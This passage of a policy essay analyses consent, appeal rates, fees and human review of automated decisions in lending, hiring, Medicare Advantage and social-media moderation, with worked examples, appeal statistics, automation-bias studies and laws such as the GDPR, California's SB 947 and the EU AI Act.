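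Meta took up the idea of a fee in November 2023, when it let European users either accept its tracking or pay for a subscription starting at €9.99 a month. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that large platforms will mostly fail to get valid consent if they offer only those two options, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta then agreed to offer, from January 2026, a choice between full personalisation and adverts that use less data. The court's ruling used the vague word "appropriate" for the fee. Guggenberger reads this strictly, as requiring a fee so small that people actually pay it, and doubts that even five dollars a month would pass.

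There is a decent argument for letting the lender charge applicants who ask for a loan officer. Suppose an officer spends an hour on each file and costs $36. Handling 80,000 refusals would then cost about $2.9 million a year. If the lender may not charge the people who refuse, it will spread that cost over all 100,000 applicants, at about $29 each, and the 20,000 who were happy with software will pay for a service they didn't use. But a fee would weigh most on people who are short of money, who are also the most likely to have a blemish on their file that needs explaining. It would also make consent harder to interpret. If a loan officer is free, a tick means that the applicant prefers software or doesn't mind it, but with a $36 fee it may mean only that the applicant didn't have $36 to spare. If the consent is supposed to justify the decision, spreading the cost seems better.

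If, as Guggenberger argues, strict consent rules are meant to make a practice harder to authorise, what a ticked box means matters less. Several technology companies, for example, chose not to launch facial recognition products rather than meet the consent requirements in state biometric data laws. For automated decisions, this strategy has two weaknesses. Like a ban, it deprives people who would gladly have consented of the option, and it works only if the firm has no other legal basis. Meta had to take consent seriously because the court had ruled that it couldn't rely on its contract terms. A European lender may still be able to use the contract exception, which the governments' draft of the Digital Omnibus would widen.

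### When refusing becomes a bad sign

Even with no fee and no queue, refusing can leave an applicant worse off if the lender draws conclusions from the refusal. In a modified version of the example, each applicant wants to borrow $1,000, and the lender adds a charge to cover the expected loss, $10 for every percentage point of risk that the borrower won't repay. The 100,000 applicants fall into five equal groups, with risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The software measures each person's risk exactly. The loan officer doesn't have the score and can't tell the groups apart, so everyone who refuses the software pays a charge based on the average risk of those who refuse. Every applicant would pay up to $15 more to have a person decide.

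| Round | Groups refusing the software | Their average risk | Charge from the officer | Who switches to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 6% | $60 | The 2% group (saves $40) and the 4% group (saves $20) |
| 2 | 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | $80 | The 6% group (saves $20) |
| 3 | 8%, 10% | 9% | $90 | Nobody |

The safest applicants leave first because they gain the most from being assessed by software. Their leaving raises the average risk of those who remain, which raises the charge and drives out the next group. The 8% group stays with the officer because switching would save each person only $10, and each would pay up to $15 for a human. In the end, 60,000 people accept the software, fully informed and without being threatened, though all 100,000 would have chosen the officer at the same price.

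The process stops when the safest people still refusing would save no more by switching than a human decision is worth to them. If *r* is their risk in percentage points, *R* is the average risk of everyone still refusing, and *h* is what they would pay for a human, that happens when

10 × (*R* − *r*) ≤ *h*

If *h* is more than $40, nobody ever leaves. At $25, two groups accept the software. At zero, only the riskiest group is left.

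Real lending won't follow this pattern neatly. The officer in the original example sees the score, so a refusal could reveal only what the applicant knows that isn't in the file, such as a job that is about to end. The effect would then be smaller, and might not go in the direction the lender expects. In the Philippine experiment the weaker candidates picked the machine, so an employer there would have reason to count that choice against them. Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi have modelled the effects of offering this choice, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the results. If the firm ignores what applicants chose, workers gain and the firm loses. If it secretly takes the choice into account, the firm and the strongest applicants gain at the expense of the weakest. Even if the firm discloses that it does this, the weakest end up worse off than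 if it had assigned interviewers at random.

A law could respond by regulating the offers. Häcker, in *Personalised Law and Personalised Transactions*, proposes an opt-in rule for personalised prices, under which a shop must always show its standard price and a personalised price may never be higher. This would prevent the crudest penalties. But the lender could follow such a rule in every round, never charging anyone who accepted the software more than the officer's charge, and still raise that charge from $60 to $90. Häcker accepts that the standard price will rise once firms know what sort of customer declines, and compares this to a supermarket's loyalty discounts. The comparison is less comforting for a loan, since a borrower who has to pay 50% more for a hearing has a reason to give it up.

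### What an equal human route would require

Consent can still be free if the human route is as fast as the software, costs the same, and leaves no record that the decision-maker can use. Applicants then have no reason to say yes except that they want to or don't mind. The practical question is what a regulator would have to require of lenders to create these conditions.

Equal speed is the hardest condition to meet literally, because no officer can phone an applicant and reach a decision within a minute. The lender could comply by delaying the software's answers for three days, but that would help nobody. A better rule would set a deadline for the human answer, short enough that few people would give up a hearing to get a faster one, and require the lender to hold its offer open in the meantime. Three days is probably short enough for most mortgages, which take weeks anyway, but it may not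 be for a loan to fix a car that someone needs for work. The lender also needs enough staff to meet the deadline in busy months. At an hour a file, 80,000 refusals need about 47 full-time officers working 1,700 hours a year, so a lender that employs 20 cannot provide the human route its form offers.

Equal cost covers more than the fee. The interest rate, the maximum loan and the documents the applicant has to produce must all be the same at the outset, though the officer may of course reach a different decision on the file. The officer should also see the same score as the software uses, if the applicant has agreed to that use of the data. It removes most of the guesswork that made refusing look bad in the example. (It also tempts the officer to rubber-stamp the score.)

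Hiding a refusal takes some care, because an officer knows that a file on the desk came by the human route. An opt-in default helps, whether inertia is right or wrong. Suppose the 15,000 applicants who would refuse software under either rule carry a 10% risk, and everyone else 5%. Under opt-out, only those 15,000 refuse, so an officer can infer a 10% risk from a refusal. Under opt-in, they are mixed in with 65,000 people who never touched the box, and the group's average risk is about 5.9%, so an officer learns almost nothing from an empty box.

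The lender would still have to keep the answer out of its pricing models, its marketing and any later application, and delete it once it is no longer needed as proof of consent. California's ban on retaliating against people who use their privacy rights would apply to a lender that punished refusals on purpose, but a model trained on past loans could learn to penalize refusals without anyone intending it. A regulator could check by having loan officers review a random sample of files from people who had accepted the software, then comparing the officers' offers with those made to people with the same score who had refused. If a gap persisted, the lender would at least have to explain it.

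Employers would find it harder than lenders to offer an equal human alternative. A lender can approve everyone who qualifies, but an employer with one vacancy has to rank applicants against each other. A recruiter who has already filled a shortlist with candidates assessed by software can leave those who chose human review waiting without ever rejecting them. To treat both groups equally, an employer would at least have to assess both before drawing up a shortlist.

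## Who asks for human review when it is available on request

Having staff decide 80,000 loan applications would take about 47 full-time officers. The lender could instead let software decide them all and have a person review a decision only when the applicant objects. Most laws on automated decisions rely on some version of this right to human review. It avoids some of the problems with consent, because people don't have to choose before they know the result, and anyone who asks for a human presumably wants one.

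But review on request has a default too. If a refused applicant does nothing, the refusal stands. The same inertia that keeps people from ticking a consent box can keep them from requesting a review, which leaves the software's mistakes uncorrected.

Suppose the software decides all 100,000 applications and refuses 30,000. Of those refusals, 6,000 are wrong, meaning a careful officer who knew all the facts would have approved the loan. Every refusal letter explains how to ask for a review, and 10% of those refused ask, whether or not the software was wrong about them. Reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes they see and never reverse a correct refusal. The lender then receives 3,000 requests, 600 of them from people it should have approved, and corrects 360 refusals, or 6% of the mistakes. If staff reviewed every refusal equally well, they would correct 3,600. At five minutes a case, reviewing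 only the requests takes 250 hours, and reviewing every refusal takes 2,500.

### How many people appeal

An appeal rate of 10% is close to the actual rate in Medicare Advantage. These private plans provide Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before certain treatments, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied all or part of 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded.

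Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate those cases from the rest. They do show that most people don't contest a refusal, even when their medical care is at stake.

The numbers are larger on social media, where software makes most of the decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform free of charge when it removes a post or closes an account, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU, 19.3 million of them automatically, and users complained about 2.25 million removals, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

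| Decision | Share contested | Share of contested decisions reversed | Reversals as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare denials, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Facebook posts removed, EU, early 2025 | 9.5% | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Facebook accounts closed, EU, early 2025 | 3.5% | 22.7% | 0.8% |

The Facebook shares are rough, because some complaints concern removals from earlier months. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in six months, nearly all for "account integrity". Many were presumably fake accounts with no real user to complain, which would help explain the low figure for accounts.

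Users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions across all platforms by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### Loans and jobs

There is much less evidence about the decisions that the GDPR's Article 22 covers, because organisations don't have to publish how many people ask for human intervention. The European Commission's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), a survey of 27,524 people, found that 41% had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated, but only 8% said they had used it.

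Even 8% is surprisingly high, because it is a share of the whole population, not of people whom software had turned down. In the same survey, 13% said they had used the right to move their data from one provider to another, though that right was less than a year old. Some respondents may have counted any switch of phone company, or any argument with a bank, as using these rights. The survey therefore can't show what share of automated refusals people contest.

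Among people who had stayed in education until at least 20, 53% had heard of the GDPR and knew what it was, compared with 36% of people overall. If people who know about the GDPR are more likely to ask for human review, those who get it will tend to be better educated.

In Britain, many employers probably don't realise that they owe candidates a human review, because they mistake their software's decisions for their recruiters' own. The ICO based that finding on talks with 30 employers, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* adds that employers do not consistently make sure candidates can challenge decisions, and that many tell them too little about how they use automation. An employer that believes its recruiters are deciding will not invite requests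 for human review, and might receive none, however many good candidates its software rejects.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Patients contested only 11.5% of insurers' denials, and insurers reversed four in five of those, or 9.3% of all denials. Nobody looked again at the other 88.5%, so the appeals figures alone can't show what share of all denials were wrong. It could be anywhere from about 9%, if every uncontested denial was correct, to about 98%, if none were.

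The trouble is that people choose whether to appeal, and they know things about their own cases. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, *r* the share of rightly refused people who appeal, and *c* the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. The overturn rate is then

*c* × *e* × *w* / (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*)

In the lender example, where *w* and *r* are both 10%, this gives an overturn rate of 12%, although 20% of the refusals are wrong. If 30% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and only 5% of the rightly refused do, the lender still gets 3,000 appeals but reverses 1,080 of them. The overturn rate triples to 36%, even though the software is as good as before.

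The lender could see the same 3,000 appeals and 1,080 reversals with very different numbers of mistakes.

| Wrong refusals | Share of the wrongly refused who appeal | Share of the rightly refused who appeal | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60% | 4.4% | 1,920 |
| 6,000 | 30% | 5% | 4,920 |
| 12,000 | 15% | 6.7% | 10,920 |

Facebook's figures vary in just this confusing way from one kind of post to another.

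| Reason for removing the post | Share contested | Share of contested posts restored |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 93.6% |
| Spam | 3.6% | 27.2% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 13.7% | 55.1% |
| Hateful conduct | 21.4% | 11.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23.0% | 17.3% |

People accused of hateful conduct complain often, and their complaints usually fail. Hardly anyone complains about a cybersecurity removal, but those who do nearly always succeed, with a restoration rate of 93.6%. That rate is consistent with two explanations. Most of these 1.6 million posts may have come from malicious accounts that never complain, with a few ordinary users caught by accident. Or the software may have caught a great many ordinary users, most of whom didn't bother to complain.

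If people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, success rates should fall as more people appeal. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, fits that pattern. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of its denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. But among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51.0%). So nobody can reliably estimate the number of mistaken denials from the appeals.

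An appeal can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the first decision. KFF points out that a denied request may have lacked the right paperwork, which the doctor then supplied. In Europe, users can take disputes with platforms to independent bodies under the Digital Services Act. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that these bodies decided in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. But in 72% of the decisions made by one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, the user won by default because the platform never sent the disputed content, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). When the centre could see the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

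Accuracy figures can hide the same problem. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and 97.6% of its automated removals were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Maynard finds that TikTok reversed 46.2% of the 15.4 million complaints it decided in the same period. The two figures needn't conflict, since users can also complain about other kinds of decision. An accuracy figure depends heavily on how the company confirms that a removal was right. If the lender counted every refusal it had not reversed as accurate, it could advertise 98.8% accuracy after correcting 360 of 30,000 refusals.

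Meta reports that it later restored 4.1% of the Facebook and Instagram items it had acted on automatically. It calls this only a rough indicator of mistakes, because not every item acted on by mistake gets restored.

### What makes people more likely to ask

People have to know that they can ask, and many platform users may not know about the independent bodies. Appeals Centre Europe wants platforms to mention these bodies in their complaints processes, according to a statement in TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count, platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints and users took 14,989 disputes to an outside body, or roughly one for every 1,800 rejections.

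Lack of notice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A Facebook user can complain to Meta directly, and the median response time is under an hour. To use Appeals Centre Europe, people have to find its website, create an account and fill in a form, then wait 65 days on average. Winning may not change anything either, because the rulings don't bind the platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for the Berlin dispute body User Rights, report figures from its cases in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. TikTok's handling of the disputed content matched the outcome at User Rights in almost 90% of cases, and that of Meta's platforms in around 13%. Because all these differences occur together, the figures can't show how much each one matters.

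Reasons should help in a different way, by improving the mix of people who appeal. An applicant who learns that the software counted a debt they repaid years ago knows that the refusal is a mistake, while one who learns that the loan was too large for their income may drop the matter. In the formula, good reasons raise *w* and lower *r*. But reasons can be hard to get. The privacy group noyb examined 121 requests for access to personal data and judged that companies had answered only 16.5% of them properly (*Digital Omnibus reality check*). All the requests related to noyb's own cases, so that share is probably lower than average.

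A form can also be too simple. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's appeals process does not let people explain themselves or attach evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. Such a form may well attract more complaints because it takes seconds to complete, but it gives the reviewer little that the software didn't already have. The model notice in ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* invites people to attach evidence and suggests what might be useful. The lender could let applicants start a review with a single button in the refusal message and offer an optional box for anything they want to add.

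Who asks for review depends partly on the deadlines for requesting it and for responding. Appeals Centre Europe takes cases about removed posts only if the platform acted in the last six months, so someone who waits longer can no longer appeal there. Under the ICO's guidance, which it is now revising, an organisation has a month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. Someone who needs a loan to repair a car will have gone elsewhere by then. It is hard to say how much a different deadline would change the number of requests, because no two of these systems differ only in their deadlines.

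Platforms may also suspend people who keep making plainly unfounded complaints. According to Maynard, they did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of those suspensions. YouTube reversed its original decision in only 9.6% of the complaints it decided. Suspensions protect reviewers from pointless work, but they could also deter a user who has made one bad complaint from making a good one.

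Help from other people seems to matter a good deal to who asks for review. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 3,000 disputes in March 2026, its busiest month, and attributes this to user groups. Part of the growth over the year came from its expansion since the previous April to cover Instagram and account suspensions. In American health insurance, a doctor can appeal for the patient and is more likely to know which document was missing. A human rights group supported the French Uber drivers whose complaints led to the Dutch fine. Helpers also know the rules, which would save people some wasted effort, since almost half of the 8,749 cases that User Rights received were inadmissible.

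### Review on request or review of everything

The best argument for reviewing decisions only on request is that applicants who appeal can supply new information. If a refusal rests on a missing document, an applicant who appeals can send it, whereas a reviewer who only opens the same file will see the same gap and confirm the refusal. Automatic review may therefore catch fewer than 60% of the mistakes unless reviewers phone applicants, which would take far more than five minutes.

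Reviewing decisions only on request also directs reviewers to the cases people care about, and it saves staff time when volumes are large. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them with no human review. Spending one minute reviewing each automated removal would take 1.6 million hours, or about 1,900 full-time staff. TikTok could perhaps manage that, since it reported 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024, before it cut the number. But the reviewers would spend most of their time on posts whose owners had not complained.

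Automatic review reaches people who don't know they can ask for a human review, can't face the form or assume that the machine must be correct. If people appeal regardless of merit, it is also as efficient as review on request. Each correction then takes about 42 minutes of reviewing time, or about $25 at $36 an hour, whether the lender reviews 3,000 refusals or all 30,000.

If wrongly refused applicants are six times as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones, as in the 36% example, review on request is much more efficient, at about 14 minutes per correction. But 4,200 mistakes remain among the 27,000 people who did not appeal. Reviewing their files would correct 2,520 of those mistakes. Each correction would take about 54 minutes and cost about $32, far less than a wrongly refused mortgage costs the applicant.

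In general, reviewing decisions that nobody contested is worthwhile if

*k* < *s* × *h*

where *k* is the cost of a review, *s* is the share of uncontested decisions that a review would reverse, and *h* is the harm that a correction prevents. For the lender, *k* is $3 and *s* about 9%, which gives the $32. For a removed comment, a one-minute review costs 60 cents. If 2% of the uncontested removals were wrong and reviewers caught them all, the loss of a comment would have to matter by more than $30, and it rarely does.

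A law can also make only part of the process automatic. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Appeals in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and in plans from the federal insurance marketplace have no such step. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers in each market reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace in 2025. A government watchdog has suggested that insurers are more careful with denials when they know that an outsider will see them, but the markets also differ in other ways. The 67% excludes smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it isn't comparable with the 80.7% for 2024. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of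 appeals behind these percentages, so the figures don't show how often people appealed.

Patients in Medicare Advantage still have to make the first appeal themselves. To find out whether the people who don't appeal need help, the lender could review a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. Reviewing a thousand files would take about 83 hours and would give the share of these refusals that reviewers would reverse, to within roughly two percentage points. That share is *s* in the formula, and it can't be estimated from appeals, however many there are.

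## Whether human reviewers correct automated decisions

The lender's reviewers have so far been unusually good, catching 60% of the wrong refusals they saw and never reversing a sound one. But some real reviewers confirm almost everything the software decides, and others overrule it when it was right. A right to human review does little for an applicant whose reviewer can't tell a wrong refusal from a sound one or isn't free to reverse the wrong ones.

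### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose the lender has staff review all 30,000 refusals, 6,000 of which are wrong. The table compares three teams who might do the work.

| Team | Share of wrong refusals it overturns | Share of sound refusals it overturns | Override rate | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 60% | 10% | 20% | 4,800 |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 9,600 |
| Cautious | 20% | 1.25% | 5% | 5,100 |

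The discerning and guessing teams overrule the software equally often, but the discerning team reduces the 6,000 wrong outcomes by 1,200, while the guessing team adds 3,600. The cautious team seldom disagrees with the software but still reduces the number of wrong outcomes.

If *c* is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers overturn, *f* the share of sound ones they overturn, and *e* the share of refusals that are wrong, review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if

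*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

When *e* is 20%, review does more good than harm only if reviewers are more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a sound one. If better software cuts *e* to 5%, they must be more than 19 times as likely, so the discerning team, at six times, would do more harm than good. Both thresholds halve if a wrong refusal is considered twice as bad as a loan that should not have been made. Under either weighting, review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the software improves.

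### Deferring to the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced readers did better but still followed many of the wrong suggestions. The study was small, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). But the radiologists could see the images and were free to disagree, so neither missing information nor pressure from a manager can explain the drop.

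Reviewers may pay the least attention when the software is good, which is when they would need to be most discerning. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. TechDispatch notes that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails in an obvious way.

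Reviewers may defer without becoming less accurate overall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) distinguishes between a person's ability to tell good cases from bad ones and the amount of evidence they want before acting. Participants who saw no recommendation kept a cautious threshold. Recommendations moved the threshold but left performance the same. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their thresholds moved too. A lender that checked only its reviewers' accuracy would miss this shift, and an applicant could lose a review because the officer had started to demand stronger evidence before overruling the software.

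Showing reviewers the software's reasons does not reliably help them correct its errors. TechDispatch cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose significantly less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation. Such explanations can apparently persuade people to accept bad recommendations as well as good ones.

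### Clerks who could disagree and rarely did

From 2014, software in almost 350 local job centres in Poland sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of information, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. About 30% were put in the third profile, which in practice brought them little help. Clerks could accept or refuse the assigned profile, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases.

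Corrections were rare even though the people using the software did not think it was nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The clerks also knew things the software didn't, because they heard people describe what kept them out of work and then had to match each answer to one of 22 options on a list.

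AlgorithmWatch mostly blames lack of time, but also fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned a change. TechDispatch adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The unemployed people had no right to challenge the result or ask for a human. After the country's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the legal basis was defective, the government moved to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

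A loan officer could easily face similar incentives without anyone making a threat. If the officer reverses a refusal and the borrower stops paying, the lender can trace the bad loan to the officer. If the officer confirms a wrong refusal, the applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without, and the lender never learns of the mistake. An officer who wants to avoid blame will confirm the refusals. To remove this incentive, the lender would have to judge officers on many decisions, including refusals they should have reversed.

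Lack of time could also limit the lender's reviews. One full-time officer working 1,700 hours a year would have about three and a half minutes for each of the 30,000 refusals, enough to read a score and a summary but not to phone anyone.

### Overruling the software when it is right

Reviewers can also trust the software too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found more of this than of deference. The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. They trained software to predict who would do well. They then showed 12 pairs of these applicants to each of 1,411 professionals in human resources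 and banking, who chose whom to hire or lend to and earned more if they chose well.

One group decided alone, another got advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic program might lead them to discriminate.

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either program than by using their own judgement. But even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, so the groups with software earned no more than the group without it. They followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared among those using the fair program, while those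 using the discriminatory program put women and Italians at a disadvantage.

These professionals were choosing between two people with advice on the screen, and no applicant had complained. They were paid for picking good performers, whether or not they avoided discrimination. The experiment is therefore a better model of a manager using a ranking than of an officer handling an appeal. But it is evidence against the idea that a warning is enough to make people filter out a program's bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, asked for guidance on when to overrule the program, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well.

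Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scored the gender balance of the candidates they viewed, clicked on and contacted, with higher scores meaning fairer treatment. The software's recommendations scored at most 0.699. The candidates that recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest results came when recruiters looked through the recommendations first and then searched by hand. So people sometimes correct a program's bias, and they seem to do it best when they can look beyond its shortlist.

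### Who knows more

Comparing the reviewer's ability with the software's makes these studies look less contradictory. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a loan officer would. The paper measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*.

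| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

A person with software usually does better than a person without it. But where the software is better than the person, adding the person makes the decisions worse than the software's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's tests on spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. On the hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On the bird photographs, the AI again got 73%, but people got 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the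 machine.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in an update that used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The combination again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and fell short of the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The earlier collection is closer to the lender's case, because loan scoring is mostly done by older kinds of software. Both collections may slightly understate how the combination compares with the better of the two, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's performance.

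When an applicant requests a review, the important difference is whether the reviewer has new information. If the applicant sends proof that they repaid a debt, the officer knows something the software didn't and may well judge that file better, even if the software is better on average. This case is closer to the bird experiment than to the hotel-review experiment. An officer who reopens the same file with no new facts is in the position of the people judging hotel reviews, at least if the software predicts repayment better than officers do. The experiments did not test appeals, so this is an inference, but it is a reason to spend money on phoning applicants before hiring more reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis is consistent with this inference. In an exploratory comparison, it found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

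### What counts as human involvement

A company can avoid both the European ban and the Californian opt-out if the law counts a person as involved in its decisions, so it has a reason to add a reviewer at the lowest cost the courts allow. Ben Wagner, a researcher whose work is discussed in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), called the result "quasi-automation" and described the human's role as rubber-stamping.

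The 2017 guidelines of the European data protection authorities are meant to prevent this. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it does not count. Under these guidelines, the Polish clerks' power to overrule would probably not have been enough.

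The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the European test in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff, not its software, had made the decisions. Uber had to prove that its staff played a meaningful role, and the court held that it had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualified these employees to judge the cases, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers.

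California's privacy regulations set three conditions for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The second condition is the most demanding for an employer or lender, since it rules out a reviewer only reading the score. But a reviewer could meet all three conditions and still agree with the software 99 times in 100, and an outsider could not tell whether the agreement came from judgement or habit.

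### A human check that no worker can waive alone

California has since gone further for existing employees with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it the first law of its kind in the United States. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the output. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The statute, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), has no exception for employees who agree to an automated decision. Only a union contract can waive the protection, and it must do so explicitly and protect workers in other ways.

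Requiring corroboration before a dismissal is a third approach, alongside opt-in and opt-out. Workers are not asked for consent, which many could not freely give. The requirement applies whether or not they notice anything beforehand or object. The law does not cover hiring, so it does not protect job applicants.

The statute's protection depends on what counts as "corroborating" a decision. The reviewer may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, or interviews with witnesses, but may also use the data that went into the output. Suppose a conveyor breaks down and a warehouse's software dismisses a worker because their scanner was idle for two hours. A reviewer could comply by checking the scanner log, which would corroborate the dismissal, without asking the shift supervisor, who could explain the breakdown. California's privacy regulations are stricter on this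 point because they ask reviewers to analyse other relevant information too.

SmarterArticles cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a warehouse system that generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". The company denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. It also said that about 300 full-time staff at its Baltimore warehouse, out of about 2,500, had lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Those figures don't show how often supervisors intervened.

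The stronger part of SB 947 may be its rule on evidence. Once someone proves that the employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. After the decision, the employer must notify the worker that software played the main part and that a human corroborated it, and the worker can then ask for a description of their own data. However, the penalty is only $500 per violation, and only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring the case, not the worker. An earlier version, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would also have made employers tell workers in advance which systems they used.

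### The AI Act's duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also explicitly mentions automation bias and, for some uses of remote biometric identification, requires two people to confirm a match separately. The EU has postponed the duties for recruitment and credit systems to December 2027.

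Enforcing these duties could be difficult even then. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a regulator who wants to prove that software swayed a reviewer needs to know what an unswayed reviewer would have decided. There may be a clear answer when the issue is accuracy, such as whether a file listed the right debts, but often there isn't one when the issue is fairness. The reviewer has to apply EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, so a vendor's fairness score does not settle the question, and two conscientious reviewers could disagree about the same shortlist.

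European data protection authorities plan a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. Most of that year falls before the AI Act's duties apply, so the authorities will mainly have to use the GDPR, including its test of real human involvement. An authority could start by asking each employer how often its recruiters depart from the software's ranking.

### False comfort

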